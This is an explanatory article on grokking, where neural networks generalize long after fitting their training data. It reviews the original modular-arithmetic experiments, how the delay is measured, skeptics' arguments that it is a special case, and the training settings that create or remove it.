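# Is grokking central to deep learning or confined to special conditions?

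## What is grokking, and what would it mean for it to be general?

Grokking, also called delayed generalization, is a pattern that sometimes appears when a neural network is trained. The network learns to answer its training examples almost perfectly, keeps failing on new examples for a long time, and then begins to answer those correctly too, without any change to the data or the training procedure. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the pattern in *Grokking*, using a word that Robert Heinlein coined in his novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*.

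Researchers have disagreed ever since about how much the pattern matters. Some think it gives an unusually clear view of how deep networks learn in general, while others think it is a curiosity of small experiments designed to produce it. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because they use "grokking" to mean different things and to defend different claims.

### Training, testing and overfitting

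A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights, whose size is called the initialization scale. An optimizer then changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, which measures how wrong the network's predictions are on the training data. Each step usually uses a batch of examples, and one pass through the whole training set is an epoch. Accuracy is a coarser measure than loss. It is the share of examples for which the answer the network gives the highest probability is correct. Loss can fall while accuracy stays the same, for instance when the probability of the right answer rises from 1% to 30% but a wrong answer still has 40%.

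To find out whether a network has learned a rule or only the examples, researchers keep some examples out of training and test the network on them. A network that does well on its training data and badly on this held-out data has overfitted. In the extreme case it has memorized, fitting the training examples one by one without learning a rule that works on other data. A common remedy for overfitting is weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every training step, so training favors solutions with small weights.

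In most large-scale training, held-out performance follows training performance closely. When held-out performance stops improving, practitioners often stop the run, assuming that more training will only worsen overfitting. Grokking is surprising because more training improves held-out performance instead.

### The experiment of 2022

Power and colleagues trained each network on part of the table of a binary operation, a rule that turns two inputs into one output. The network had to fill in the rest, much as in a Sudoku. Most of the tables were for addition, subtraction, division and several two-variable polynomials modulo the prime 97, which means that only the remainder after division by 97 counts. Others were for ways of combining two rearrangements of five objects, which form the group S5. Every number or rearrangement appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't show that 5 comes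 after 4, or even that the symbols stood for numbers.

The best-known run used a random half of the 97 × 96 = 9,312 equations in a modular division table as training data. The network was a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, with two layers and about 400,000 weights. It came close to perfect training accuracy in under 1,000 steps. Held-out accuracy barely improved until step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. With the team's usual batches of 512 equations, a million steps is more than 100,000 passes through the same 4,656 equations. The held-out loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall, so anyone following ordinary practice would have stopped the run long before it succeeded.

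According to their appendix, the authors trained this network without weight decay and for ten times their usual number of steps to emphasize how late generalization can begin. Most of their other runs used strong weight decay, which more than halved the amount of data the networks needed to generalize compared with most other adjustments they tried.

The networks took much longer to generalize when they had less data. On the S5 table, with a training share of around 25 to 30%, removing one percentage point of the data increased the median time to 99% held-out accuracy by 40 to 50%. Removing five points would therefore multiply it by between five and eight. The time to fit the training data stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and, if anything, shortened as the data shrank. With plenty of data, the training and held-out accuracy curves ran close together. The long delay was therefore typical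 only when the dataset was close to the smallest from which the network could generalize within the training budget. On one polynomial, x³ + xy² + y, the networks never generalized, even with 95% of the table to learn from.

These networks were large enough to memorize their training data. When Power and colleagues replaced up to 3,000 training answers with wrong ones, every network still reached 100% training accuracy, including on the wrong answers. They left open why a network that can memorize this well would go on to learn the rule. They also did not claim that ordinary training looks like this. They recommended the tables as a test bed that needs little compute because the separation between training and held-out performance was much more pronounced there than on natural data.

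### Measuring the delay

Putting a number on the delay takes two first-passage times, that is, the moments at which a quantity first crosses a set level. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, who also trained small transformers on modular division, define the generalization delay of a run as

delay = max(0, *E*held-out − *E*train)

where *E*train is the first epoch at which training accuracy reaches 99% and *E*held-out the first at which held-out accuracy reaches 98%. If the network reaches the held-out level first, the subtraction gives a negative number and the delay counts as zero: the network generalized at once and did not grok. The two levels differ on purpose. Some runs sat just above 98% for many epochs before they caught up with the training accuracy, and Song and Ye did not want to call that grokking.

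Any such level is a choice, and the choice can matter a great deal. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, trained small language models for 2,000 steps and checked whether they preferred sentences like "The mushroom went bad" to "The mushroom gone bad". The counterpart of held-out data was the set of sentence pairs whose key phrase never occurred word for word in the training text. For this kind of verb, accuracy on those pairs in one run first reached

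| Accuracy level | First step at which the model reached it |
|---|---|
| 70% | 500 |
| 75% | 600 |
| 80% | 800 |
| 85% | 1,400 |
| 90% | not within 2,000 steps |

Every row describes the same model and training run. With a threshold of 70%, the model generalizes at step 500. With 85%, it generalizes almost three times as late, and with 90%, it doesn't generalize at all. Muckatira and colleagues use 80%, in a test where guessing gives 50%. The step subtracted from this one, when the model fits its training data, can vary much less with the threshold. In the arithmetic-style experiments where networks fit their data completely, training accuracy passes every plausible threshold at nearly the same time. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) reports that using a criterion based on training loss instead of 99% training accuracy changed that time by no more than 20 steps.

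In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) study a model simple enough to solve with equations, in which one input feature determines the answer and many others are noise. They derive exactly how the boundaries between early generalization, grokking and failure depend on the test accuracy the researcher requires. Weight decay can keep the model from ever reaching a high target, so a run that fails to reach 95% may still reach a lower target after a delay.

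Papers also differ in how they decide whether and when a run has grokked. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, require 99% accuracy on both training and held-out data. They label any run that misses the held-out threshold within its training budget "did not grok", and they report the number of such runs but exclude them from the average delay. This is a sensible way to handle missing values, but the average then omits any run whose delay outlasted the budget. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) counts a crossing only if accuracy stays above the threshold for three checks in a row, because at high learning rates (large steps) accuracy can keep crossing the threshold without settling.

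*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) departs further from the original meaning by counting a run as grokked if its best held-out accuracy reaches 70%, regardless of training accuracy. In its example of addition modulo 10, held-out accuracy stayed near chance for about 320 to 760 epochs and then rose sharply, which looks like the classic curve. But training loss also stayed at its chance value for much of that time, and training accuracy was only slightly ahead of held-out accuracy during the rise, so the network was slow to learn even the training data. A "grok rate" of 90% on this definition means that 90% of runs reached the held-out threshold, whether or not they generalized late.

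### More and less grokking-like runs

Researchers have not settled on a single definition of grokking, so it helps to treat it as a matter of degree. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) identify three features in how researchers use the word. A run looks more like grokking if there is a long delay between strong training performance and strong held-out performance, if training accuracy is near-perfect, and if the eventual rise in held-out performance is abrupt.

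The 2022 division run clearly has the first two features, but its abruptness is more debatable than the famous plot suggests. Validation accuracy rose from almost nothing to near-perfect between step 100,000 and step 1,000,000, which looks like a jump on a logarithmic axis but took up most of the run. Ootani's addition runs have the sharp rise but not the long gap. Muckatira and colleagues measured a lag of a few hundred steps, and a model that meets their 80% criterion is still some way from perfect even on the phrases it has seen.

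Abruptness is also the feature that depends most on how it is measured. *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking* (2024) offers a way to quantify it, by fitting the same S-shaped curve to training and held-out accuracy and comparing how steep the two are. But accuracy can rise steeply without any sudden change in the network. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, demonstrate this with a linear model, which only computes a weighted sum of its inputs. They count a prediction as correct if its error is below a fixed threshold. Training loss and held-out loss both decline smoothly, but held-out loss declines more slowly because training directly reduces only the training loss. Held-out error therefore falls below the threshold later, and held-out accuracy climbs late, even though nothing notable happens in the model at that moment.

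### Three claims about generality

Calling grokking general can mean at least three things. The prevalence claim is that the generalization delay occurs in ordinary training, meaning training done to get a useful model. The mechanism claim is that the processes behind grokking also occur in ordinary training, whether or not a delay is visible. The value claim is that studying grokking teaches us something useful about deep learning, however rare grokking is.

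All three go beyond the well-established observation that grokking can be produced in many settings. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on images, language and molecules. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in Gaussian processes and linear regression, neither of which involves a neural network. But practitioners may still never encounter grokking unless they set out to produce it.

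The mechanism claim can hold where the prevalence claim fails. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, for example, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) trained a tiny network to tell whether the first three digits in a string of thirty 1s and 0s contained an odd number of 1s. The other twenty-seven digits were irrelevant. The network first memorized its 1,200 training strings using all thirty digits. Weight decay then shrank the weights attached to the irrelevant digits, and held-out accuracy rose sharply when the last of those weights were gone. Most of the weights had been moving smoothly from the memorizing solution toward the generalizing one throughout. With stronger weight decay the delay disappeared, and training and held-out loss fell together. Weight decay was presumably still removing the influence of the irrelevant digits in those runs, but the accuracy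 curves didn't show it. Something similar might happen in large language models. Pearce and colleagues raise the possibility that these models grok many things at different speeds, which could leave the overall curve smooth.

The reverse is also possible. Suppose researchers found delays in every ordinary training run they examined, but all were of the kind Levi and colleagues describe, which only reflect where someone set the threshold for a correct answer. The prevalence claim would be true. But the usual explanation for modular arithmetic, in which a circuit (a part of the network that carries out an identifiable computation) for the general rule gradually takes over from memorization, would not apply to those runs. The value claim would also be weaker, because we could learn little from such delays, however common they were.

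The value claim also does not depend on either of the others. If a single arithmetic network recovers its held-out performance after prolonged overfitting, any theory that rules out such recovery is false, whether or not a commercial model ever does the same. Jeffares and van der Schaar take roughly this position. They see little evidence of grokking in real applications but still think it useful for testing broad theories. Pope, another skeptic, worries that results from such simplified settings will not carry over to realistic ones. That is an objection to the mechanism claim, and it also threatens the value claim, because a process could occur in both settings but matter far less in one of them. Showing delayed generalization in an image classifier would not answer Pope, and listing what grokking research has taught would not answer Jeffares and van der Schaar, because each reply addresses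 a claim that the skeptics did not make.

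## Why do some researchers call grokking a special case?

Researchers who regard grokking as a special case mostly accept the experiments. They argue that the delay needs an unusual combination of data and training settings, which makes it a poor guide to networks trained in the usual way. Quintin Pope made this argument in 2023, in a review of seven works on grokking. Jeffares and van der Schaar made a related one in 2025, in a position paper at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Between them, they and the researchers they draw on rely on five premises:

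1. Grokking appears mainly on small algorithmic datasets, such as tables of modular arithmetic, according to Jeffares and van der Schaar.
2. The effect weakens as the training set grows. Power and colleagues observed this in 2022, and Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, confirmed it later that year.
3. On other kinds of data, Jeffares and van der Schaar maintain, researchers have produced grokking only by greatly inflating the initialization scale, as in *Omnigrok*.
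4. Better training settings remove the delay. Liu and colleagues drew this conclusion from their experiments, and Pope builds his argument on it.
5. The curves look striking partly because of how researchers plot them. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, make this point about accuracy, and Pope makes it about the logarithmic time axis.

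All five claims are empirical, though the one about the time axis is mostly arithmetic. The claims about where grokking appears depend on where researchers have looked, and a few good counterexamples would weaken them. Calling grokking an "artifact" or a product of "bad" training also makes a judgment about what matters in deep learning.

### Pope's argument: recovery from a bad start

Pope was enthusiastic at first and thought the 2022 experiment was a minimal example in which researchers could study the mechanism behind generalization. By 2023 he thought grokking was probably "a not-particularly-important optimization artifact", a side effect of the way training adjusts the weights. He considered it no more central to generalization than a network's ability to learn from the training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and then classify the test images.

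His diagnosis rests mainly on *Omnigrok* and on the work of Liu and colleagues, who trained small networks with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. They sorted the runs by how long each took to reach 90% accuracy on training and held-out data. Some networks generalized promptly, some generalized late, some only memorized the training data, and some failed to fit even that. On a map of the settings, the networks that generalized late lay between those that generalized promptly and those that only memorized. Liu and colleagues concluded that grokking seemed to be "an undesirable phase that stems from improperly tuned hyperparameters", the settings that the experimenter chooses. In a transformer learning addition modulo 53, they could remove the delay completely with enough dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

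Pope inferred that networks grok when their training setup is moderately bad. The setup must be bad enough that the network memorizes first, but it must also include some weak regularization, a pressure toward simpler solutions, that eventually leads the network to generalize. With a better setup, the network wouldn't memorize first. "The ideal network doesn't grok," he wrote. On this account, MNIST classifiers don't normally grok because practitioners have tuned their training extensively, while hardly anyone has done the same for modular arithmetic. Pope expects the developers of very advanced AI to use good setups too, so he doubts that lessons from grokking would carry over to their systems.

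More recent work supports the idea that grokking occurs only in a narrow range of settings. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, networks learning addition modulo 97 grokked only within a small range of weight decay, and with too little or too much they failed to generalize at all. Changing weight decay alone didn't make the networks generalize promptly, so the result fits the view that grokking needs special conditions better than the view that it results from bad tuning.

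Pope also ran his own experiment. He reported that he could "fully avoid grokking on modular arithmetic" by leaving out weight decay, using a low learning rate, training on the whole dataset at every step and calculating the loss with high numerical precision. He meant that the network never generalized, not that it generalized without a delay, as he explained when a reader asked in the comments. Its held-out loss had not come down within the 30,000 steps of the run. With batches of only 50, or with a much higher learning rate, the network did generalize in that time.

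So the experiment supports only one half of the diagnosis, that recovery depends on some regularizing influence, which the noise from small batches or large steps can supply. To support the other half, that a good setup removes the delay, Pope needs the results of Liu and colleagues and of *Omnigrok*. The run may also have been too short even for the conclusion he drew. The reader who questioned him noted that a network without explicit regularization might need one to ten million steps.

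Pope also objects that the arithmetic experiments compare two extremes. In them, a network moves from memorization, the most complicated way to fit the data, to something close to the simplest. In realistic training, many solutions generalize to some degree, and Pope wants to know which of them the network develops. It may not be obvious which is simplest, so explaining why a general rule replaces memorization might not help much to explain which solution develops.

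He dislikes the name for a similar reason. In Heinlein's novel, to grok something is to understand it deeply, and Pope thinks the word anthropomorphizes the network, as "attention" does when applied to the part of a transformer that routes information. He suggests "eventual recovery from overfitting". A reader preferred "delayed generalization" because it emphasizes the delay, not the speed of the eventual change. "Grokking" can suggest that the network has reached a kind of insight that ordinary networks lack, when a better-trained network might have learned the same rule within the first thousand steps.

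Pope's conclusion is more modest than the word "artifact" implies. He accepts that grokking is related to generalization and that researchers could learn from it, but he doesn't think the evidence so far makes it more promising to study than ordinary image classification or language modeling.

### The "edge case" argument and its sources

Jeffares and van der Schaar call grokking an edge case, which they define as a phenomenon that challenges our intuitions "without appearing prominently in practical deep learning applications". They give the same label to double descent, in which held-out error falls, rises and then falls again as networks get larger. Rarity in practice is part of the definition, so calling grokking an edge case isn't evidence that it is rare. Their evidence is in a paragraph headed "Practical Irrelevance", which cites studies that support its claims to very different degrees.

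The claim about data is the best supported. Liu and colleagues studied a toy network that added numbers below ten. Their theory predicted that the network would need about 40% of the addition table to find a unique orderly arrangement of the numbers, which let it generalize. Training runs matched this prediction. Above 40%, the network found the arrangement faster when it trained on more of the table.

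However, "more data" in these experiments means a larger share of one small table. The delay might not vanish on every large dataset, because a larger dataset may also contain harder things to learn. Kumar and colleagues varied the amount of data and the difficulty of the task separately. At a fixed difficulty, adding data eventually brought the training and held-out curves together. When they made the task harder without adding data, the network could fail to generalize at all. With more data it could grok, and with still more the curves coincided.

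Carvalho and d'Avila Garcez (2025) provide direct evidence against the special-case view in *Grokking Explained*. They built two synthetic datasets and sampled the subcategories unevenly, so that the training and test data had different distributions. This reproduced grokking, and they concluded that scarce data is strongly associated with it but does not cause it. They also found that grokking can occur with dense data and little tuning of the training settings. Because they created the imbalance on purpose, their experiments don't show grokking arising in ordinary training. But real training sets often underrepresent some kinds of example, so this condition is more realistic than hugely inflated starting weights, which are uncommon in practice.

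The least-supported claim is that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic scenarios have failed. The example given is *Faith and Fate*, in which Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. Training ran for 420,000 steps, well after accuracy on problems like those in training had leveled off, and cost $50,000. A second model, which learned to write out the intermediate steps, trained for 30,000 steps and cost $40,000. Neither model improved on the problems the team used to look for grokking.

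But those problems came from outside the range of the training data. On new problems from within that range, the fully trained models were nearly perfect. The experiment therefore tested whether long training would eventually extend a skill to more complex problems. That is harder than the 2022 experiment's test, which drew training and held-out equations at random from the same table. The training was also short by the standards of grokking research, at 60 passes through the data for the first model and 40 for the second, compared with more than 100,000 in the best-known modular division run. Dziri and colleagues suspected that the task was too difficult, and added that grokking through still longer training would be too inefficient to be useful. That is a fair practical point, but their negative result does little to show that ordinary delayed generalization is absent from large models.

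Jeffares and van der Schaar also say that studies of other kinds of data report normal generalization except with an inflated initialization. For this, they cite a 2024 version of *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023). Every training experiment in the 2023 version uses modular arithmetic or permutations, so that version can't show what happens with images or text.

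The positive half of the claim has better support. To produce grokking on MNIST, Liu and colleagues trained on only 1,000 images and set the initialization scale to 9. They call grokking "rare" at the start of their paper, but later say the MNIST result shows it is "a more general phenomenon in machine learning". The two descriptions are compatible because grokking may rarely occur unless researchers deliberately induce it, even if inducing it is easy.

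Grokking can also occur without inflated weights. Kumar and colleagues produced it on random numerical data by changing only the answers that the network had to learn. The network generalized immediately when its initial features suited the answers well, never generalized when they suited them very badly, and grokked in between. This is a counterexample to the idea that grokking outside arithmetic always depends on the initialization scale, but it hardly resembles a problem that a practitioner would face, since the researchers constructed the answers from the network's own starting state.

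Miller and colleagues found another way to induce grokking on algorithmic data, by adding input dimensions that contained spurious information. Jeffares and van der Schaar see this as another sign that the effect needs contrived conditions. Miller and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, that grokking may be possible in any model whose search for a solution is guided by both error and complexity. Both groups accept the experiment, but Jeffares and van der Schaar are asking where grokking actually happens, while Miller and colleagues are asking where it is possible.

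### The accuracy metric

Jeffares and van der Schaar, citing Kumar and colleagues, write that grokking often looks dramatic because of the choice of metric. This is true of some tasks, including one that Kumar and colleagues reexamined, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce the numerical outputs of a "teacher" network. As in the linear models of Levi and colleagues, accuracy on this task depends on how large an error researchers still count as correct. The accuracy curve from a single run appeared to show grokking only at some thresholds. The training loss and held-out loss moved together throughout, and Kumar and colleagues call the apparent grokking a mirage.

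In modular arithmetic, by contrast, an answer is either right or wrong, and the delay appears in the loss as well as the accuracy. In one run, Kumar and colleagues found that training accuracy became perfect after about 2,000 epochs, when the training loss was near 0.06. Held-out loss fell below that level only after 3,000 to 4,000 epochs, just when held-out accuracy rose. Measuring accuracy didn't create the delay, although it did hide earlier changes in the held-out loss, which had been moving from the beginning while held-out accuracy stayed flat. The same is true of the original division run, in which the held-out loss also fell late.

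The metric objection therefore undermines particular demonstrations, mainly those that put a threshold on a numerical prediction. It doesn't explain away the original phenomenon, and Kumar and colleagues didn't intend it to. They used it to argue that researchers should study grokking by looking at the loss.

### The logarithmic time axis

Most of the famous plots put training steps on a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase takes up the same width. Suppose a network fits its training data by step 1,000, stays at chance on held-out data until step 10,000, and reaches near-perfect held-out accuracy at step 100,000. On an axis from 1 to 100,000, the run divides up like this:

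| Stage of the run | Share of training steps | Share of the logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the training data, to step 1,000 | 1% | 60% |
| No progress on held-out data, to step 10,000 | 9% | 20% |
| Held-out accuracy rising, to step 100,000 | 90% | 20% |

The rise takes up 90% of the training but only a fifth of the plot, so it looks like a sudden jump near the end. Pope measured the original division plot the same way and estimated that the rise takes up roughly 80 to 95% of the run, depending on where it is taken to start and end.

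He notes that grokking can also be rapid, most often when training includes an explicit regularizer such as weight decay. The division run didn't use an explicit regularizer.

The objection also does not explain the delay. In the example, the network fits its training data at step 1,000 and matches that performance on held-out data at step 100,000. This gap covers 99% of the steps but only 40% of the logarithmic axis. On a linear axis, the rise would look gentler and the delay longer. The objection is therefore serious for anyone who considers abruptness the essence of grokking, but it has little force against someone who cares about generalization long after overfitting.

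### Does a rare delay mean a rare process?

If the premises about data and training settings are broadly right, and practitioners who use plenty of data and well-tuned settings almost never see a long delay, that would be strong evidence against the prevalence claim. It would be much weaker evidence against the mechanism claim, because good tuning might hide a process without stopping it. Stronger weight decay may have done this in the small network of Pearce and colleagues.

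A simulation by Varma and colleagues shows how grokking could depend on how quickly a network learns a solution that generalizes. They combined two ready-made sets of answers, which stood in for circuits in a network. One was correct on both training and test data, while the other was correct on the training data but confidently wrong on the test data. Training adjusted the strength of each, and weight decay favored the generalizing set because it could produce the same output with smaller weights. When the generalizing set was slower to learn, the simulation grokked, with test loss falling only after a delay. When both sets were learned equally fast, test loss fell together with training loss, even though weight decay still favored the generalizing set.

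Varma and colleagues expect circuits in realistic networks to differ in efficiency and learning speed too. A language model needs many kinds of circuit, for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on, and these probably develop at many different rates. In their account, modular arithmetic is unusual because its circuits fall into two distinct groups, one that memorizes quickly and one that generalizes slowly, with nothing in between. That would explain why the small experiments show a sharp transition while curves elsewhere are smooth. But this is a conjecture, because smooth curves are equally compatible with hidden grokking and no grokking at all.

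Good tuning might also remove the process behind grokking. Kumar and colleagues trace grokking to a switch from lazy training, in which a network fits the data while its internal features barely change, to rich training, in which it learns new features. Scaling down the network's output shortened the delay until it vanished, both on MNIST and in a small transformer learning modular addition. In their account, the network then learns useful features right away, without a long lazy stage first.

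Whether such a run contains "the process behind grokking" depends on what the phrase means. If it means the late switch from one kind of training to the other, Pope is right that the network has nothing to recover from, because no such switch occurs. If it means learning features that generalize, the run does contain the process, which just starts earlier. This broader reading makes the mechanism claim easier to defend but less informative, since nobody doubts that useful networks learn features that generalize. To test the narrower reading, researchers would have to look inside networks that generalize promptly and check whether a memorizing solution forms first and is later replaced.

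## Which training conditions create or remove the delay?

To grok, a network must fit its training data before it learns the general rule, and it must keep learning afterward. A training setting can make memorization easier, or it can change whether and how fast the network leaves the memorized solution. The same adjustment can therefore shorten the delay in one experiment and prevent generalization in another.

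### Weight decay and learning rate

Liu and colleagues mapped these effects in their 2022 experiments with a toy network. The network stored each number as an adjustable value, called its embedding, and added the embeddings of the two inputs. A second part of the network, the decoder, then had to produce the answer from that sum. The team varied the decoder's learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.01 and its weight decay from 0 to as much as 20, and gave each run one of four labels:

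| Outcome | Training accuracy passes 90% within 100,000 steps | Held-out accuracy passes 90% within 100,000 steps | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorization | Yes | No | – |
| Confusion | No | No | – |

Liu and colleagues called their map a phase diagram, after the charts that show when a substance is solid, liquid or gas. A fast decoder memorized with little weight decay and ended in confusion with heavy weight decay. They explain that if the decoder learns much faster than the embeddings, it fits the training answers while the embeddings are still disordered. The orderly arrangement that gives correct answers to new sums then arrives late or never. Smaller initial embeddings favored comprehension, as did large batches combined with a low learning rate, whereas small batches helped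 the network in Pope's experiment.

The boundaries on this map are imprecise because the addition task had only 55 distinct sums. Training used 45 of them, so one answer among the ten held out could change how a run was labeled.

Later experiments give firmer numbers for weight decay. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports ten runs at each of eight values, all on arithmetic modulo 97 with a learning rate of 0.001:

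| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Average step at which they generalized |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – |

Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 made the networks generalize six times as early, but above 1.0 the effect reversed. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo found the same pattern in a two-layer network (*Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, 2024). Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0 reduced the delay, while values of 10 and 50 prevented grokking. Like Pope, they suggest that grokking may result from poor tuning.

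The learning rate matters partly because it multiplies weight decay. At each step, weight decay shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the product of the two settings. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, that is 0.1% per step, which would halve the weights in about 700 steps if nothing else changed them. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) tested the effect of this product on modular addition, using an 84-by-90 grid of learning rates and weight decays. The time to generalize was inversely proportional to the product, as the paper's theory predicted. Very strong decay prevented the networks from fitting the training data.

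Harder tasks lengthen the delay. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) describes networks trained on several modular operations at once. With a weight decay of 0.1, they took about 98,000 steps to grok two tasks and 152,000 to grok three. With a weight decay of 0.2 to 0.3, they took 28,000 to 45,000 steps, and without weight decay they never grokked.

In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa tested two network designs and found a narrow working range of weight decay in only one. That design was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. They trained it with SGD, an optimizer that applies the same learning rate to every weight. The MLP grokked in all three runs at each weight decay tested from 0.0001 to 0.001, and its average delay fell from 220,000 steps to about 25,000 as weight decay increased. At 0.002, it could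 no longer fit the training data.

The other design was a transformer with AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. It failed to grok at 0.01 but grokked in every run from 0.1 to 5.0, a fifty-fold range. Manir and Rupa tried no value above 5.0. In the ten-seed experiment above, no run grokked at 5.0, so there is no universal upper limit.

All of these networks trained on only 20% of the addition table. Manir and Rupa chose that share because with more data the networks generalize without the delay.

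### Depth, architecture and activation function

Manir and Rupa also varied the network's design. Their two-layer MLPs grokked in four of five runs, four-layer MLPs in none, and eight-layer MLPs in three of five. The eight-layer networks had extra features that stabilize training, including shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it. Manir and Rupa conclude that deeper networks need such stabilization to grok.

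The failure of the four-layer networks is weak evidence about the effect of depth, because Manir and Rupa's own data suggest that the weight decay was too strong. The networks that failed were 256 units wide and had a weight decay of 0.002. Four-layer networks that were twice as wide, with a weight decay of 0.0005 and a higher learning rate, grokked in all five runs without any shortcuts, after an average delay of 45,600 steps. When Manir and Rupa discuss the failed settings in a different experiment, they conclude that the weight decay kept the network from memorizing the training data.

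Manir and Rupa's comparison between architectures has a similar problem. With the original settings, the average delay was 45,600 steps for the MLP and 50,800 for the transformer. They then chose the best weight decay for each architecture from three trial runs and repeated the comparison with five runs. The MLP's average delay fell to 26,800 steps, while the transformer's stayed at 50,800. They treat the ratio of 1.9 as the true architecture gap and say that the first comparison had put the transformer at a disadvantage. But the transformer's supposedly better setting did not shorten its average delay over five runs, and the delays varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 38,745 steps) that the ratio is not very informative.

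The activation function, the simple nonlinear function a network applies to each unit's output, had a clearer effect. Four-layer MLPs grokked after 45,600 steps on average with GELU, a smooth function, compared with 196,800 for ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The advantage was about as large on modular multiplication. But it depended on weight decay, because at the stricter setting GELU networks never grokked and ReLU networks grokked in two of five runs.

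### Initialization scale

In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues use the weight norm, a measure of the overall size of a network's weights, to explain why most networks don't grok. They trained the network as well as they could at each of a series of fixed norms and recorded the losses. Plotted against the norm, training loss was L-shaped, high when the weights were very small and near zero beyond a certain size. Test loss was U-shaped, with its lowest point at an intermediate norm.

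Where the weights are larger than this intermediate value, the two curves disagree. A network that starts there quickly finds a nearby solution that fits the training data and does badly on the test data. The training loss then gives it almost no reason to move, and only weight decay or some other regularizing influence slowly shrinks the weights. If *w*₀ is the starting norm, *w*c the norm at which the network generalizes and *γ* the weight decay, the norm falls roughly as *w*₀e^(−*γt*), so it reaches *w*c after

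*t* ≈ ln(*w*₀ / *w*c) / *γ*

where *t* is training time, counted as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The logarithm makes the starting norm a weaker control than weight decay. Starting at eight times *w*c instead of twice *w*c triples the delay, but cutting weight decay to a tenth multiplies it by ten. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) contains a proof of a similar pattern for ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. There, the time to generalize was inversely proportional to weight decay and grew only logarithmically with the initialization scale, which also postponed the fit to the training data.

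This account told Liu and colleagues how to induce grokking on ordinary kinds of data. They enlarged the starting weights and used very few training examples:

| Task | Training examples | Starting weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,000 | 9 times standard | Test accuracy improved long after the network fitted the training set |
| Judging whether film reviews are positive (IMDb) | 1,000 | 6 times standard | The network fitted the data within 100 steps and began to generalize around step 1,000 |
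| Predicting an electrical property of molecules (QM9) | 200 | 3 times standard | Test loss fell sharply around step 10,000 |

*Omnigrok* reports cutting MNIST from 60,000 images, while the team's earlier paper reports cutting it from 50,000 in the same kind of experiment.

Liu and colleagues call grokking outside algorithmic data "relatively weak". On the film reviews, the rise was gradual, and the comparison run differed in two settings, with standard starting weights and no weight decay. In the earlier paper's phase diagram for MNIST, a run needed only 60% held-out accuracy to count as having generalized. On the reviews and the molecules, the training and test curves had similar shapes when the dataset was large, so there was no mismatch between them to produce grokking. None of the three tasks produced grokking from standard starting weights.

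Modular arithmetic shows the delay without enlarged starting weights, unlike digit classification, and *Omnigrok* attributes the difference to how much each task depends on learning a good internal representation. Raw images of digits are already fairly easy to separate, so a better representation might raise accuracy from 95% to 100%. In arithmetic on arbitrary symbols, it raises accuracy from chance to 100%. A starting weight norm that suits the disordered representation is too large for the orderly one, so the network begins where it can fit the training data without generalizing. When Liu and colleagues held a transformer's weight norm at 0.8 times its starting value throughout training on modular addition, the delay almost disappeared.

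Manir and Rupa found some support for the idea of a critical norm. In five networks of the same width, the weights had shrunk to a similar average size by the time each network grokked, although one took 180,000 steps and another 12,000. But they ran each network only once, and experiments on numerical precision show that networks can grok without their weights shrinking at all.

### Numerical precision

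A classifier gives each possible answer a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer. Once a network answers every training example correctly, it can lower this loss without learning anything new by multiplying all its scores by the same number greater than 1. Its answers stay the same, and their probabilities move closer to 1.

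In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found that after networks had fitted a modular addition table, much of each update only scaled up the existing weights, especially in the last layer. They call this naive loss minimization.

The scores then grow until rounding errors distort the loss. In the common 32-bit number format, adding anything smaller than about 0.0000001 to 1 leaves exactly 1. Once the right answer's score leads all the others by about 16 or 17, rounding removes the other terms from the softmax total. The computed probability is then exactly 1 and the loss exactly 0, and the right answer no longer contributes to the gradient, which the optimizer uses to change the weights. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. A 64-bit format only postpones it until the lead reaches about 36.

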